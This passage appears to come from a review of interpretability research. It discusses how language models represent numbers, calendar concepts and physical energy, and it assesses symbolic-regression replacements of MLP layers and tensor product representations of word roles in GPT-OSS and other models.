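For counting, the selected formula uses only the first four of the six digits. Tan and colleagues suggest a link to proofs that transformers cannot count exactly when inputs can be arbitrarily long, but those proofs do not rule out exact counting over six digits. Six binary digits form only 64 strings, so a researcher could list the model's answer for each one and see whether it ignores the last two digits.

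### How language models add

Two studies of the activations give different accounts of how language models reach their answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined three mid-sized models and found that they encode a number a approximately as

$$h(a) \approx C\,\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\Big]$$

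where the periods T are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and C is a fitted matrix. A point that moves along a line while it goes round a circle traces a helix, so they call this a generalised helix. They argue that the models add by combining the angles of the two numbers, as the small networks trained on modular addition do.

In the sum 37 + 25, 37 is at 252° and 25 is at 180° on the circle with period 10. The angles add up to 432°, which is equivalent to 72°, the position of every number that ends in 2. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 133.2° and 90°, and their sum, 223.2°, is the position of 62. The period-10 circle gives the last digit precisely, and the period-100 circle gives the approximate size of the answer.

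Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, describe a "bag of heuristics" instead. They found neurons that respond to simple patterns, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and raise the scores of matching answers. For 37 + 25, one neuron might raise the scores of answers from 55 to 70 and another the scores of answers that end in 2, and only 62 fits both patterns. According to Nikankin and colleagues, an unordered collection of such rules explains most of the models' accuracy.

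The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron could compute cos(2π(a + b − 2)/10) and fire only when the result is close to 1. It would then be using a cosine to implement a heuristic, responding to sums that end in 2. It is harder to determine whether all the neurons together carry out one procedure.

If the helix account is right, symbolic regression could find short formulas for some of the activations, provided the search receives the correct sines and cosines. There may be no short formula to find if the model instead relies on hundreds of separate rules. In both studies, researchers recognised a pattern themselves and then fitted or classified the model's parts accordingly, without using symbolic regression.

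### Circles and energy

Language models also arrange some concepts other than numbers along curves. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that models place the days of the week and the months of the year on circles. Their interventions indicated that the models use these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. A formula for one coordinate of such a circle has to contain a sine or cosine of the day's number, so a researcher must number the days before fitting it. The calendar gives days and months an obvious order, which most concepts lack.

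Physical quantities give a search better material, because physicists already have formulas for them. Song, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, gave the language model Qwen3-14B a written list of the positions of three masses connected by springs. The list covered 32 to 512 moments. The model then had to predict the third mass's position for the next 32 moments, while the researchers supplied the positions of the other two. Its forecasts improved with longer lists, although nobody had trained it on this task. (Using examples in the prompt in this way, without any change to the weights, is called in-context learning.)

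Song and colleagues recorded the activations just before each prediction and calculated how strongly each one correlated with the system's energy. The correlations were stronger for longer lists. They also estimated that activations more closely correlated with energy contributed more to the predicted number. The same pattern did not hold for displacement, so they argue that the energy signal is not simply copied from the input.

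These results are correlations, not a fitted formula, and the model may encode something other than energy. If nothing damps the springs, energy stays constant throughout each run, so only differences between runs can produce the correlation. An activation that tracked the size of the swings would also correlate with energy. Symbolic regression could help, because the researchers know every position and speed. A formula that combined the squared speeds and the squared stretch of each spring in the right proportions would be much better evidence that the model encodes energy.

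### Replacing layers with formulas

Tan and colleagues also fitted formulas to parts of a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and ran a substitution test. Each MLP takes 1,536 numbers, expands them to 8,960 and reduces them back to 1,536. PySR cannot search for formulas with so many variables, so the researchers first compressed the inputs to 32 principal components and the outputs to eight. PySR then used 6,000 examples to find a formula for each of the eight outputs. During the test, the model used these formulas to calculate the eight values, then expanded them to 1,536 numbers for the next layer.

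In the paper's first version, they replaced three evenly spaced MLPs out of 28 with formulas. Perplexity rose by 3.14 from a baseline of 10.62, and the model processed text 8.3% faster. When they compressed the inputs and outputs but kept the original MLPs, perplexity rose by 3.11. They concluded that compression caused almost all of the increase in perplexity and the formulas only about 1%.

The later version tests every layer and gives a more complicated picture. Here the researchers began with the layers whose replacement did the least harm. The table shows how much perplexity rose, followed by the gains in speed and memory from using formulas:

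| MLPs replaced | Formulas | Compression only | MLPs skipped | Speed gain | Memory saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 2.25 | 7.4% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 3.42 | 4.27 | 4.56 | 12.6% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 19.72 | 58.73 | 40.82 | 28.8% | 26.8% |

For up to three layers, the formulas again do about as well as the original MLPs with compression. With ten layers, the formulas do much better, and using the original MLPs with compression is worse than skipping the MLPs altogether. A likely reason is that compression gives each MLP activations unlike those it was trained on, and its errors carry over to the next compressed layer. A simple formula may respond less erratically to such inputs. If so, the formulas are useful replacements but poor descriptions of how the MLPs behave on the same inputs.

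The formulas themselves fail in one layer near the start of the model, where compression alone raises perplexity by 4.8 but adding the formulas raises it by 1,982. Compression is therefore the main problem in the middle layers that Tan and colleagues chose to replace, but not in every layer.

The comparison with skipping shows that the formulas preserve something useful, but it is a fairly weak control. The researchers skipped an MLP by replacing it with a function that returns its input unchanged. Because a transformer adds each MLP's output to the existing activations, this function may add a copy of the input, whereas deleting the MLP would add nothing. It would be more informative to replace each MLP with its average output, which requires no formula, or with a linear map fitted from the 32 inputs to the eight outputs, which needs only 264 numbers. If the linear map did as well as PySR's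 formulas, we could learn nothing about the MLP from their sines and reciprocals.

The speed gains are also modest. With five layers replaced, the model had a perplexity of 14.21 and processed about 5,300 tokens per second. Tan and colleagues list the unmodified Llama-3.2-1B with the same perplexity and about 6,050 tokens per second. The two models divide text into tokens differently, so the comparison is approximate. The researchers present the method as a proof of concept and say it may not compete with established ways to speed up a model.

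Even a perfect substitution would leave the formulas hard to read. Their variables are principal components, which need not have any meaning.

### A formula for words and their positions

A different approach starts with variables that people understand. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, describe a sentence or list as a set of "fillers", such as words, each paired with a "role", such as subject or second item. They then approximate the network's activations with the formula

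$$W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

Here f is a list of numbers for the filler, and r is a list for its role. ⊗ is the tensor product, which multiplies every number in f by every number in r. The matrix W and the constants b convert the sum inside the brackets into the network's coordinates. Cognitive scientists call this sum a tensor product representation. Paul Smolensky, one of the paper's authors, proposed it in the 1980s as a way for neural networks to encode symbols.

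Consider "house boat" and "boat house". Let house be (1, 2) and boat be (3, 1), and let the roles be (1, 0) for the first word and (0, 1) for the second. Adding the two words gives (4, 3) in either order, so the order is lost. With roles, "house boat" becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\otimes(1,0) + \begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\otimes(0,1) = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&3\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

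while "boat house" becomes the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 2). W then mixes these four numbers, so every activation may depend on both words even though the structure underneath is simple.

Training adjusts f, r, W and b to bring the formula's values as close as possible to the network's activations. McCoy and colleagues choose the set of roles by hand, so the method fits the parameters of a form chosen in advance rather than searching for the form. This makes it more like SINDy than PySR, and the list of roles corresponds to SINDy's library.

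The formula's structure is short enough for a person to read, but it has too many constants to read. In the sentence experiments, f and r each had 100 numbers, so their tensor product had 10,000. For a model with 5,120 activations per token, W alone then has about 51 million entries.

### Substitution tests with roles

McCoy and colleagues first tested small networks trained to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. They replaced the encoded list with the formula's approximation and let the rest of the network produce the answer. When the roles gave each letter's position from both ends of the list, average accuracy was at least 97.3% for every combination of task and architecture.

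Two controls show that this result was not inevitable. Accuracy was poor when every letter had the same role, so that the formula included which letters were present but not their order. Roles based on each letter's neighbours also did worse, even though the 729 neighbour roles gave the formula more parameters than the 21 position roles. For networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order is irrelevant, the formula without order worked reasonably well.

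They then examined the activations of seven language models at the full stop after a list or sentence. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from these activations, and then gave it the formula's approximations of them instead. The network reconstructed simple sentences, such as "The spy helped the poet", perfectly.

For more complex sentences, the formula's approximations worked better than the real activations. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, a separate network reconstructed 71% of sentences from the real activations and 96% from the approximations. McCoy and colleagues argue that the model has the structure described by the formula, but only imperfectly, and that the formula removes the noise. They may be right, but then the formula does not describe the activations exactly. These tests also cannot show that a language model uses the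 structure, because the separate network reconstructed the sentences.

The next experiment removed that weakness. The researchers gave GPT-OSS six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar. In every layer, they replaced its activations for the input with values from the formula, except for text that was the same in every question, so GPT-OSS had to answer from these values. The best roles were specific to the task, such as "adjective describing the object" or "second letter in the list called x". With these roles, accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points. The experiments took more than 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips.

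This is a strong result, but it has two limits. First, the researchers counted correct answers without checking whether they matched the original model's answers. GPT-OSS solved 76% of the logic problems, and a replacement could solve just as many while failing on different ones. Second, the roles came from a program the researchers had written to analyse each input. For a question such as 7 + −6 × 3, the formula records the position of each number but does not multiply or add, so it does not show whether the model uses a helix, a set of heuristics or something else.

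### Moving a word to another role

If the formula is right, subtracting one filler–role pair from the activations and adding another should change the input that the model responds to. McCoy and colleagues tried 31 types of edit on GPT-OSS, and on average 90.3% had the intended effect. These are some of them:

| Edit | Success |
|---|---|
| Replace a number in an arithmetic expression | 97.8% |
| Swap the positions of two numbers | 97.8% |
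| Move a letter from one list to another in code | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |

For example, they started with "The economists stopped the polite tourists", subtracted the contribution of "polite" as an adjective modifying the object, and added its contribution as an adjective modifying the subject. The model then responded as if the input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Moving a relative clause sometimes also required the model to change a verb from singular to plural.

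When the researchers edited only the activations at the word being changed, they could still replace one word with another almost as reliably, but moving a word to another role worked much less well. This suggests that information about a word's identity is mostly stored at that word, while information about sentence structure is spread over several words. The edits also show that the model responds to the encoded structure, which a probe does not show.

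A formula of this kind could still succeed by using a separate code for every word-role pair, such as "scientist as subject", without any general rule for combining words with roles. To check this, McCoy and colleagues left some pairs out when they fitted the formula. For example, the fitting data might include "scientist" as an object but never as a subject, and the formula would then have to approximate the activations for sentences with "scientist" as the subject.

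If the network had no general rule, the best strategy would be to put the familiar words in place and guess the order of the others. With n unfamiliar pairs, this succeeds once in n! attempts, or one time in six for three pairs. The formula did substantially better for all the language models' full stops and for all of GPT-OSS's six tasks except arithmetic. Among the small networks, only the standard transformer trained to interleave letters failed to beat the guess. The researchers also ran the test on artificial networks whose codes they knew, and the test correctly distinguished those with a general rule for combining words with roles from those without one. The formula generalised for the first group and failed for the second.

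The results do not show which set of roles the network uses. A more detailed set can imitate a simpler one, and several other proposals for encoding symbols are special cases of the same formula. McCoy and colleagues say they aimed to show that some formula of this kind fits, not to determine which one.

### Obstacles of scale

The most obvious obstacle is the number of activations. Tan and colleagues needed seven to eight hours on a laptop processor to find 24 formulas, or about 19 minutes each. Without compressing the outputs, one MLP in Qwen2.5-1.5B would need 1,536 formulas, which would take about 20 days at the same rate. The searches are independent, so more computers could solve that problem. The number of inputs is a harder problem, because a formula with six leaves can be filled in about 12 billion times as many ways with 1,536 variables as with 32.

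Compression reduces this number by keeping the principal components with the most variance, but these are not necessarily the ones that later layers use, as the damage from compression alone shows. Tan and colleagues suggest learning a better projection, or choosing the projection and the formulas together.

The directions of features also overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed that a small network can store more features than it has dimensions if only a few are active at once. For example, three features can fit into two dimensions if their directions are 120° apart. Reading one feature also picks up −0.5 times each of the others, but this does little harm if the others are usually zero.

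When many features share an activation, its full formula may contain thousands of terms, nearly all of them zero for any given input. Symbolic regression would probably miss the terms that are rarely nonzero. If a feature is active for one token in 100,000, a random sample of 6,000 tokens has a 94% chance of containing no example of it. The formula could fit that sample well and still fail when the feature appears.

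Sparse autoencoders are a common way to separate shared features. They rebuild the activations from a large set of learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. A researcher could fit formulas to these features instead of the raw activations. But the rebuilt activations are never exact, and even a small error could change the number Qwen3 predicted, so Song and colleagues worked mainly with the raw ones.

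Even if the features were separated, a formula would still lack input variables. The energy of masses on springs is a function of their positions and speeds, but there is no agreed list of measurable quantities for calculating whether a sentence is sarcastic or a request is dangerous. The words are available, but they are not numbers, and the meaning of a sentence depends on their arrangement.

Tensor product representations avoid part of this problem by learning a list of numbers for each word and role. The Python programs that Hayes and colleagues fitted to attention heads avoid it by taking text as input. Both can describe structure that an equation made of sums, products and sines would express badly. But McCoy and colleagues could specify the roles only because arithmetic, logic, code and simple grammar have known rules. They expect a wider range of text to require a method that finds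 the roles automatically. Some of them used such a method on small recurrent networks in 2020, but they have not yet tried it on a large language model.
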